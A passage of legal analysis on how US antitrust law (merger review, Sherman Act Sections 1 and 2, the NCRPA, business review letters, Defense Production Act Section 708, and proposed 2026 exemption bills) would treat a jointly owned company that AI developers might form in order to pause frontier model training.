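The agencies have usually asked merging companies to sell some of their assets. According to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0*, Ferguson wants them to sell complete lines of business to strong buyers chosen in advance. For the training pool, this would mean selling one developer's entire training operation to a rival that had not agreed to pause.

Conditions on how the company behaves would disturb the plan less, but Ferguson warned in 2025 that they are often difficult or impossible to enforce and can turn the FTC into a monitor of individual firms. Legal 500 reports that by September 2026 he was somewhat more open to them in vertical mergers, which combine a supplier with its customers. The training company would supply its owners, but it would also combine direct competitors, so his later remarks would only partly apply.

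The FTC accepted conditions of this kind in 2018, when Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, the largest supplier of solid rocket motors. Northrop had to sell the motors to its three competitors in missile systems and keep its motor business separate from the rest of the company. The training company could likewise promise to supply its models to outside developers and to keep each parent's product plans hidden from the other parents. These promises are compatible with a pause in training, but they address unequal access, whereas a pause would leave outsiders and parents alike without new models.

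Only a promise to keep producing would directly address the government's concern about output. Paramount made such a promise to settle the states' suit over Warner Bros. Discovery. According to Skadden, it must release 30 films a year in theaters, with financial penalties if it falls short and a possible forced sale of other assets. A similar promise from the training company might require one new frontier model a year, which the developers could not accept without giving up the pause.

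The agencies could instead cap the length of the pause, allow it only when an independent evaluator found a specific danger, and require the company to return the parents' chips and staff after a few years. Developers mainly worried about particular models could accept these terms. But returning the assets would keep the parents as potential competitors, and a plaintiff would use that to argue that the company had never become a single firm and that its pause was an agreement among its owners.

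## Antitrust rules that still bind the company after it is formed

Suppose the full training pool of A, B, C and D clears merger review, and a court agrees that the company made its own decision to halt a training run. Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to the halt. But as Burger noted in *Copperweld*, a single firm remains subject to Section 2 of that Act and to Section 5 of the FTC Act. Plaintiffs could also challenge the company's formation years later, and Section 1 would apply to any agreement it made with an outsider.

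### Why a pause alone does not exclude rivals

A firm violates Section 2 by monopolizing if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power willfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. Justice Antonin Scalia restated this test for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). He wrote that merely having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful, because the hope of such profits leads firms to take risks.

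The training company would probably have monopoly power at first. Courts typically require a market share of at least 60 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), and the four developers in the earlier example together had 90 percent. The pause could also be evidence of monopoly power, because a company that withholds improvements for a year and loses few customers probably has little competition.

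Exclusionary conduct would be much harder to prove. In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed an antitrust treatise's definition, under which conduct is exclusionary if it tends to reduce rivals' opportunities and either isn't competition on the merits or is unnecessarily restrictive.

Producing less usually improves rivals' opportunities. If the training company stopped for a year, outside developers E and F could catch up and win its customers. Subscribers to the four assistants might be worse off, but that harm falls in the gap that Justice Stevens criticized in his *Copperweld* dissent.

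A monopolist can also give up sales to hurt a rival. Schoen (2005), in *Exclusionary Conduct After Trinko*, gives the example of *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), where a newspaper refused advertisements from anyone who also advertised on a new radio station. The newspaper lost revenue, as a pausing company would, but its purpose was to keep advertisers away from the station. A pause that did not require customers to avoid a rival would very probably be lawful under Section 2.

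### Chips, power and new competitors

A pause achieves little if outsiders overtake the company, so its directors would be tempted to hold them back. Section 2 of the Sherman Act limits how they could do so.

Making aluminum takes a great deal of electricity, and the producer Alcoa once got power companies to promise not to supply anyone else who wanted to make it. The government sued, and a 1912 consent decree ended the restrictions. A training company that signed similar contracts with utilities or chipmakers would risk the same kind of suit.

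The company could more easily defend buying chips for its own use. In *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co.* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger company of overpaying for logs to deprive it of supplies. The Supreme Court held that the sawmill had to show that the high log prices caused the larger company to sell lumber below cost, and that the larger company was likely to recoup its losses later.

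This test is hard to apply if the company leaves its chips idle, because a court would have no sales to compare with the company's costs. A plaintiff would argue that the company bought the chips only to keep them from others. The company could answer that it needed them to run existing models, do safety research, or resume training after the pause.

Contracts the parents signed for ordinary business reasons before the pause would be safer than new ones. Releasing the unused capacity would be safer still, but outsiders could then rent it and train the models the company had decided to delay.

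The company might instead buy E and stop its training. If the company had 90 percent of the market and E had 5 percent, the purchase would raise the HHI by 900 points, nine times the increase that triggers the agencies' presumption under Section 7. The government could also sue under Section 2. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington required only that Microsoft's conduct be "reasonably capable of contributing significantly" to its monopoly power, without proof that the young rivals it suppressed would have succeeded. The Congressional Research Service notes that commentators disagree about whether this lenient standard covers acquisitions.

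### Customers who depend on the models

Many businesses build products on a developer's models. Suppose the training company takes over B's contract to supply models to G, which makes legal software that competes with the parents' assistants. If the company stopped supplying G, a court would start from the rule that a firm may choose its customers. *Aspen Skiing* is the leading exception.

Aspen Skiing Company (Ski Co.) owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years the two companies sold a joint six-day ticket for all four and usually divided the revenue according to where people skied. For the 1978–79 season, Ski Co. would continue the ticket only if Highlands accepted a fixed 12.5 percent of the revenue, a smaller share than it had received in any of the previous five seasons. One of Ski Co.'s directors later told a Highlands official that he had wanted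 to make an offer Highlands "could not accept".

Highlands refused, and the joint ticket ended. Ski Co. then would not sell lift tickets to Highlands even at full retail price, and it turned away skiers carrying vouchers backed by money in a local bank. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5 percent in 1976–77 to 11 percent four years later. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, and the judge trebled the award and ordered the two companies to offer a joint ticket again.

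The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed without dissent. Ski Co. had given up profitable sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason, so the jury could conclude that it had accepted short-term losses to weaken its smaller competitor.

Colorado's attorney general had also sued both companies in 1975, alleging that their negotiations over the joint ticket let them fix prices. They settled in 1977 by agreeing to set their own ticket prices before negotiating. A training company could likewise be sued over the terms on which its owners agreed to supply a rival, and sued again for ending that supply.

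*Trinko* limited the exception. A 1996 statute required local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors. Verizon, the established company in New York, left many orders from competitors unfilled, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under Section 2.

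The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. Ski Co. had chosen to cooperate with its rival, presumably because it was profitable, whereas Verizon had shared its network only because the statute required it to. Ski Co. also refused to sell its rival something it already sold to the public, while Verizon's competitors wanted access to internal parts of its network that it had never marketed. Scalia also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and supervise the details of the sharing.

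An unreleased model resembles the internal parts of Verizon's network, so outsiders would very probably have no right to it. G would have a better claim if B had sold it a model for years and the company then cut G off, refused G's offer to pay the usual price, and kept selling the same model to businesses that did not compete with the parents.

A safety reason would help if it concerned G's own conduct, such as a failure to prevent misuse. Withdrawing a dangerous model from everyone, including the parents' assistants, would be easiest to defend. If only the parents kept the model, the company would need to explain why it was safe in their products but not in G's.

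Who made the decision would also matter. According to a footnote in *Aspen Skiing*, the same conduct would have been illegal per se if three independent rivals had acted together. If the parents' representatives voted to drop G, G could argue that competitors had agreed to boycott it. A ruling that the company acted alone when it halted training would not settle this, because courts apply the single-entity test to each decision separately.

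### *FTC v. Meta* and monopolies gained by combination

Section 2 can also apply to the deal that created the company. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the source of the two-part test that Scalia restated, the Supreme Court held that Grinnell had monopolized the market for monitored alarm services, where it had gained its dominant position partly by buying competitors. The four developers would have gained their 90 percent by combining, so a plaintiff could argue that the founding deal was the exclusionary conduct, even if the later pause was lawful.

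The FTC brought a late challenge of this kind against Meta, then called Facebook, which had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had reviewed both purchases and let them proceed, but it sued at the end of 2020, alleging that Facebook had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking".

Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia allowed the theory to go to trial but ruled for Meta in November 2025. He explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that the FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, because the statute it relied on lets it seek injunctions against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. By 2025 Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts.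 Most of the rest went on videos like those on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, which left Meta's share too low for a monopoly.

This reasoning would make it hard for the FTC to win a late Section 2 case against a training pool. If outsiders caught up during a two-year pause and took half the market, the pool might have no monopoly left to challenge by the time of a trial. If outsiders stayed behind, the FTC would have a stronger case than it had against Meta. The agency claimed that Meta had made its apps worse, but Boasberg found that they had continually improved. A company that had deliberately stopped improving its models would have trouble showing similar improvement.

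The ruling may be reversed. The FTC appealed on January 20, 2026 (Bloomberg, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026), and more than two dozen state attorneys general supported the appeal (Perlman, *States Back FTC's DC Circ. Appeal In Meta Monopoly Case*, 2026). Meta has urged the appeals court to accept Boasberg's focus on present competition (Koenig, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*, 2026). The court will hear argument in January 2027.

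### A Section 7 suit years after closing

The FTC might have done better under Section 7, which does not require proof of monopoly power and covers completed acquisitions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Boasberg's finding would not have defeated a Section 7 claim.

The leading case on delayed challenges to acquisitions is *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957). Du Pont, which made paints and fabrics, bought about 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. General Motors became a very large customer, buying about two-thirds of its automotive finishes from Du Pont by the 1940s. The government sued in 1949, three decades after the purchase.

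The Supreme Court ruled for the government against Du Pont, four to two. It held that the government may act whenever an acquisition threatens to harm competition, and that courts should judge the threat as of the time of the suit. In 1961 it required Du Pont to sell its shares. Justice Harold Burton argued in dissent that the legal test is an acquisition's likely effect when it is made. The majority's rule still stands, though Burton's concern is reasonable because a buyer cannot know how a market will look 30 years later.

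A training pool that was lawful when it was formed could therefore be challenged later. The agencies might clear it while several strong developers remained outside, then sue after those developers failed. HSR clearance would not protect it from lawsuits by the government or private plaintiffs. Jeld-Wen, a door manufacturer, bought a competitor in 2012 after the Justice Department reviewed the deal and took no action. A customer sued in 2016, and in 2021 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Jeld-Wen to sell a factory.

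### Promises from suppliers and other developers

The single-entity argument covers only the company and, at most, its parents. If the company and E agreed to stop training, their agreement would be a contract pause. A conditional announcement is also risky. If the company announced that it would pause for as long as E did, and E then stopped, a plaintiff could describe the announcement as an offer and E's halt as acceptance.

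A supplier's promise to sell only to the training company would also be concerted action, though courts usually judge agreements between buyers and sellers under the rule of reason. If a chipmaker with a tenth of the supply made that promise, outsiders could still buy from the rest, and a court might see little harm. It would be much more concerned if the chipmaker had most of the supply. Section 3 of the Clayton Act restricts exclusive deals for goods, such as chips, but not for services, such as rented cloud computing.

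Several suppliers acting together would be worse. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organized an agreement among toy makers to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs, with each agreeing on the understanding that the others would too. The training company would do much the same if it promised each cloud provider that the others would also refuse to rent to E. A provider that refused E for its own reasons would not have made an agreement.

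### Shared directors and unfair methods of competition

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and for companies with little competitive overlap. Plaintiffs do not have to show that the arrangement harmed competition.

An executive of A and an executive of B could both sit on the training company's board without automatically breaking this rule, since neither would serve both A and B. A's executive could break it if the training company also sold models to businesses that A wanted as customers. An independent director of the training company, chosen by the parents for their expertise, could not sit on the boards of both A and B.

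Forming an LLC might not avoid Section 8. The statute refers to corporations, but in 2023 the FTC applied it to a deal between the gas producer EQT and an investment firm organized as a partnership. Companies usually resolve Section 8 cases by having the director resign, so the law is more likely to change who sits on the board than to end the pool.

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair methods of competition". This covers everything the Sherman Act forbids and some other conduct, including an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, settled FTC charges that its chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to invite its only major rival to end a price war. If the training company's chief executive publicly proposed that E and F pause as well, the FTC could bring a similar case even if neither responded.

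Courts have limited the FTC's authority. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against makers of lead additives for gasoline, who had followed similar pricing practices without agreeing to do so. The court required evidence of either anticompetitive intent or the absence of a legitimate business reason. A documented safety concern would be a good defense to a claim that the company's halt was unfair in itself.

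### Who can sue

| Plaintiff | What it can seek | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers and business customers | Treble damages, legal fees and an injunction | Showing that unlawful conduct, rather than a lawful pause, cost them money |
| Excluded developers | The same | Showing that the company excluded them |
| State attorneys general | Injunctions, a breakup, and treble damages for residents | Delay can bar their claims |
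| Justice Department | Injunctions, a breakup and, for serious violations, criminal penalties | Proving the case in court |
| FTC | Its own orders, and injunctions from a court | Cannot seek treble damages |

Subscribers would be the most likely to object to a pause, since their assistants would stop improving. They would also have the weakest Section 2 claim, because the pause would not exclude anyone. E would have no complaint about the pause because it would gain customers. But it could sue if the company cut off its access to chips or models, and its treble damages might be large.

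E's customers would find it harder to recover damages. In *Trinko*, Stevens and two other justices would have dismissed the case because AT&T's customer was harmed only through the harm to AT&T, which could sue itself. Federal law also generally denies damages to buyers who did not buy directly from the violator. The training company could cite that rule against subscribers, who pay the parents, but doing so would be awkward after arguing that it and its parents were one firm.

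Damages claims normally expire after four years. Suits for an injunction have no fixed deadline, but courts can dismiss those that private plaintiffs or states bring too late. For that reason, the federal appeals court in Washington in 2023 upheld the dismissal of the states' case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Delay is not ordinarily a defense to a suit by the federal government, so one administration's decision to leave the company alone would not bind the next.

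## Exemptions and official clearance for jointly owned companies

A training company that lost the single-entity argument, or expected to fail merger review, could ask Congress to exempt the joint arrangement from antitrust law, or ask enforcement officials to announce that they do not intend to sue. The fullest precedent for exempting a jointly owned company comes from the newspaper industry.

### The Tucson newspapers

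In 1940 Tucson, Arizona, had two daily newspapers with separate owners. The *Star* made a small profit and the *Citizen* lost money. That year they agreed to run their businesses together for 25 years, a term they later extended to 1990. They formed a company that they owned equally, Tucson Newspapers, Inc., and gave it their printing and delivery equipment. Each paper kept its own reporters and editors.

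The company sold both papers and their advertising at jointly set prices, then divided the pooled profits in an agreed ratio. The owners also promised not to run any competing business in the county. Their combined profits before tax rose from about $27,500 in 1940 to more than $1.7 million in 1964.

The Justice Department sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the newspapers in *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969). Justice William O. Douglas thought the Section 1 violations were plain enough to prove without a trial. The joint prices were illegal per se, the fixed profit shares weakened each paper's reason to compete, and the promise not to compete divided the market. The Court rejected the owners' argument that the *Citizen* had been a failing company in 1940, because the paper had not been about to close and its owners had not tried to sell it.

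The decision is a problem for a full training pool because the Tucson papers had done much of what A, B, C and D would do to look like one firm. They had handed over their equipment, fixed their profit shares, and agreed that neither could leave without the other's consent. Two appeals judges later counted pooled profits in favor of the Dayton hospitals, but in Tucson the pooling was one of the violations.

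The developers could answer that the Court decided *Citizen Publishing* 15 years before *Copperweld* and did not consider whether the newspapers and their jointly owned company were one firm. They could also cite *Dagher*, where the Court accepted prices set by a joint company. But Shell and Texaco had stopped competing in that company's market, while each Tucson owner still published its own newspaper, much as each developer would still sell its own assistant.

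### The Newspaper Preservation Act

Publishers in 22 cities had similar arrangements, and they asked Congress for help. The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 made the existing arrangements lawful if at most one of the papers was likely to be financially sound when they signed. The Tucson papers could restore theirs despite the judgment against them. Any new arrangement needs the attorney general's written consent, and all but one of the papers must be in "probable danger of financial failure". The papers must also keep separate news staffs and set editorial policies independently.

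The exemption covers joint printing, sales, prices and division of revenue. It does not cover predatory pricing or anything else that would be illegal "if engaged in by a single entity". The statute therefore exempts the newspapers' joint business decisions from Section 1 but not Section 2, which is roughly the treatment the developers would seek in court.

Detroit's two daily papers, the *News* and the *Free Press*, applied for approval of a joint arrangement in 1986. Both were losing money after years of holding down their prices. An administrative law judge recommended refusal, partly because each paper had been fighting for dominance while expecting such an arrangement to rescue it if it lost. Attorney General Edwin Meese approved the plan in 1988, but lawsuits delayed it until November 1989.

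An exemption for failing newspapers gave publishers a reason to run up losses, and an exemption for dangerous AI models could similarly give developers a reason to exaggerate the danger. But Congress was trying to keep a second newspaper in print, whereas the developers would be asking for permission to produce less.

### The research and production act and a member's other research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is open to any industry. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, not the per se rule, and to consider worldwide capacity where appropriate when defining the market. That could help the developers bring Chinese competitors into the analysis.

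If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual damages, plus interest and legal fees. If subscribers proved that an unlawful agreement had cost them $200 million, they would ordinarily receive $600 million, but only $200 million from a venture that had given notice. The same limit applies to claims under state antitrust law.

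The act does not protect an agreement to restrict a member's "other research and development activities" unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent someone from misappropriating the venture's confidential information or results. If engineers from B had seen the joint company's training methods, the act would probably protect a promise not to use those methods at B. But a long pause would require a broader promise, such as B agreeing to train no frontier models for two years because they were dangerous, and the act would not protect that.

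The act also excludes agreements that restrict members' production outside the venture or the sale of their own products, so the parents could not use it to protect an agreement to delay new versions of their assistants.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) describes the NCRPA as excluding agreements that restrict output. The statute's exclusion is slightly narrower, because it does not cover limits on the venture's own production. A joint company that normally trained models could therefore argue that its decision to halt one run was protected, but a company formed only to stop training would have trouble showing that it was a research or production venture.

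Felstead suggests amending the NCRPA to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a transparent process with time limits and review. An amendment would also have to change the exclusion for members' other research.

The act does not excuse an unlawful acquisition. The developers would still have to file under the HSR Act where it applied, and the government could still sue under Section 7.

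### Business review letters

A company that wants to know whether the Justice Department would sue over a plan can request a business review. It must describe the plan fully before carrying it out. The department may decline to answer, or it may write a letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. It generally publishes the request and its reply.

A favorable letter describes the department's intentions only on the day it is written, and the department may later change them. According to its rules, the department has never brought a criminal case against companies that received such a letter after full disclosure. The letter doesn't bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs, although a judge might find its reasoning persuasive.

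*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article, argues that these procedures suit AI research badly. Reviews often take months, but researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw need to warn other labs quickly. They may also lack the formal contract that an NCRPA notification calls for. Neither problem would matter much for a joint training company, since its founders would need contracts and months of merger review anyway.

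Reviews can also be quick. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies aimed to answer requests related to the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In July 2020, the Justice Department told Eli Lilly and five other companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about capacity for making antibody treatments. But that plan was meant to increase supply, and a request to reduce supply would be much harder to approve, even if the department answered it quickly.

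### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors when conditions may threaten the national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

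Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. They lose the defense if their purpose was to violate the antitrust laws.

The government has used Section 708 to arrange military shipping and, in 2020, to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Using it for a pause would be unusual, but the section does not expressly require agreements to increase output. Officials could argue that delaying a model would protect power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks. A court might still doubt that Congress meant the section to cover agreements to stop an industry's research.

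Section 708 might also cover the creation of a joint company, since the defense applies to actions that carry out the approved agreement. That argument appears to be untested, and a company that relied on it would have permanently pooled assets but an approval that lasts five years.

The developers cannot use Section 708 without the government. In late 2026 this requirement was the larger obstacle because, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, President Trump had repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

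### The waiver dispute of September 2026

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express). Miller (2026), writing for Law360, describes the request as covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

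OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He was referring to conversations, and he is probably right that rivals can lawfully discuss most technical dangers.

FTC chairman Ferguson was suspicious because the companies seeking an antitrust exemption were also asking for regulation. He thought regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with one another. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in remarks quoted by Mondaq, adding that this was his personal opinion. The combination would be a real danger, but the exemption alone would not do much to keep competitors out, since developers that paused would give outsiders time to catch up.

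Associate Attorney General Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and he said that anyone at a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the agencies reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. That statement concerned technical details such as the signs of an attack, so it gives little support to an agreement on when to train or release a model.

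Two Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said existing laws already covered "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Antitrust Division, said the labs could make safe products without coordinating, and that the law did not prohibit legitimate work together on safety. Neither argument addresses the concern of developers who say no one will slow down alone. Kanter's point would help them only if a court agreed that a joint slowdown was legitimate safety work, and *Professional Engineers* makes that doubtful.

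Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with the four developers, but outsiders would have reason to worry even if the four were sincere. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also rejected the exemption and any role for the companies in writing the regulations. He proposed making companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm. Liability would give each developer a reason to be careful, but it might not make one stop while its rivals continued.

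When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed antitrust experts in November, most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or faster review letters. One cited a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that accepting safety as an excuse would let companies justify restraints with other social goals. A few were more open to special treatment, and one thought that explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

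### The bill that would exempt a pause

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had proposed something more generous before Amodei published his essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23, would allow competitors to agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI, provided the agreement's "exclusive purpose" was to reduce listed security risks. These include weapons development, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such dangers substantially more likely.

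The developers would not need approval to pause, but they would first have to notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing, describing the risk and the proposed limits. If someone sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. That could be hard for A, whose popular assistant would earn more if a better model were delayed. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a sincere pause by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall, perhaps because a Chinese developer would take the lead.

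*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Sen. Jim Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese companies that copy American models. The office listed Google and Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, among the supporters, and stressed that the bill prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. In the bill's text, those prohibitions apply only to the section on sharing information. For a pause, the main safeguard is the requirement of an exclusive purpose.

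An earlier version gave officials more power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta proposed for the annual defense bill in June, required notice to the FTC as well. The exemption would have ended if either agency found that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

Neither version mentions acquisitions. The developers could argue that the agreement to found their company was an agreement to limit training, but if the company also trained and sold models, those other purposes would count against it under the exclusive-purpose test. A company that existed only to stop training would fit the test better, but it would be the easiest for a merger court to condemn.

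### What each route protects against

| Route | Section 1 | Merger law | Private damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute like the Newspaper Preservation Act | Exempts approved arrangements | Exempts the arrangement itself, but not one owner's purchase of another | Blocks claims over exempt conduct |
| NCRPA | Guarantees the rule of reason, but not for limits on members' other research | No exemption | Actual rather than treble damages, after notification |
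| Business review letter | States that the Justice Department does not intend to sue | No substitute for merger review | No protection |
| Section 708 | Gives a defense for a government-sponsored agreement | Possibly covers forming the company, but untested | Gives the same defense |
| Schiff and Banks's bill, if enacted | Gives a defense if the pause has an exclusive security purpose | Does not mention acquisitions | Gives the same defense |

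Section 708 and the Schiff and Banks bill could shield developers from private damages for a pause, whether they paused through a joint company or by contract. Developers who obtained either protection would have much less reason to create a joint company, except to make cheating harder. The NCRPA and a review letter would be more useful to a joint company that trained models and expected to pause only occasionally.

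### Congress and the agencies in December 2026

None of this had produced an exemption by the start of December. The House version of the Schiff and Banks bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), still showed no further action in late August. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December 1 the bipartisan push over that bill was about restricting chip exports to China. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

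The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. The Just Security article argues for legislation because guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. People who helped shape the Schiff and Banks bill wrote the article, but it is right about this limit. Even after the 2014 statement on cyberattacks, Congress passed an exemption for sharing information about them, which took effect 20 months after the statement.

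The incoming Democratic majorities seem more interested in giving officials power over developers than in letting developers coordinate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers that stopped under such an order would not have agreed with one another to stop, so Section 1 would be a much smaller concern. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

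Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed federal charters for AI companies. Her framework would prohibit interlocking boards and cross-equity stakes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Depending on how Congress wrote those terms, four developers might be unable to own a training company together.
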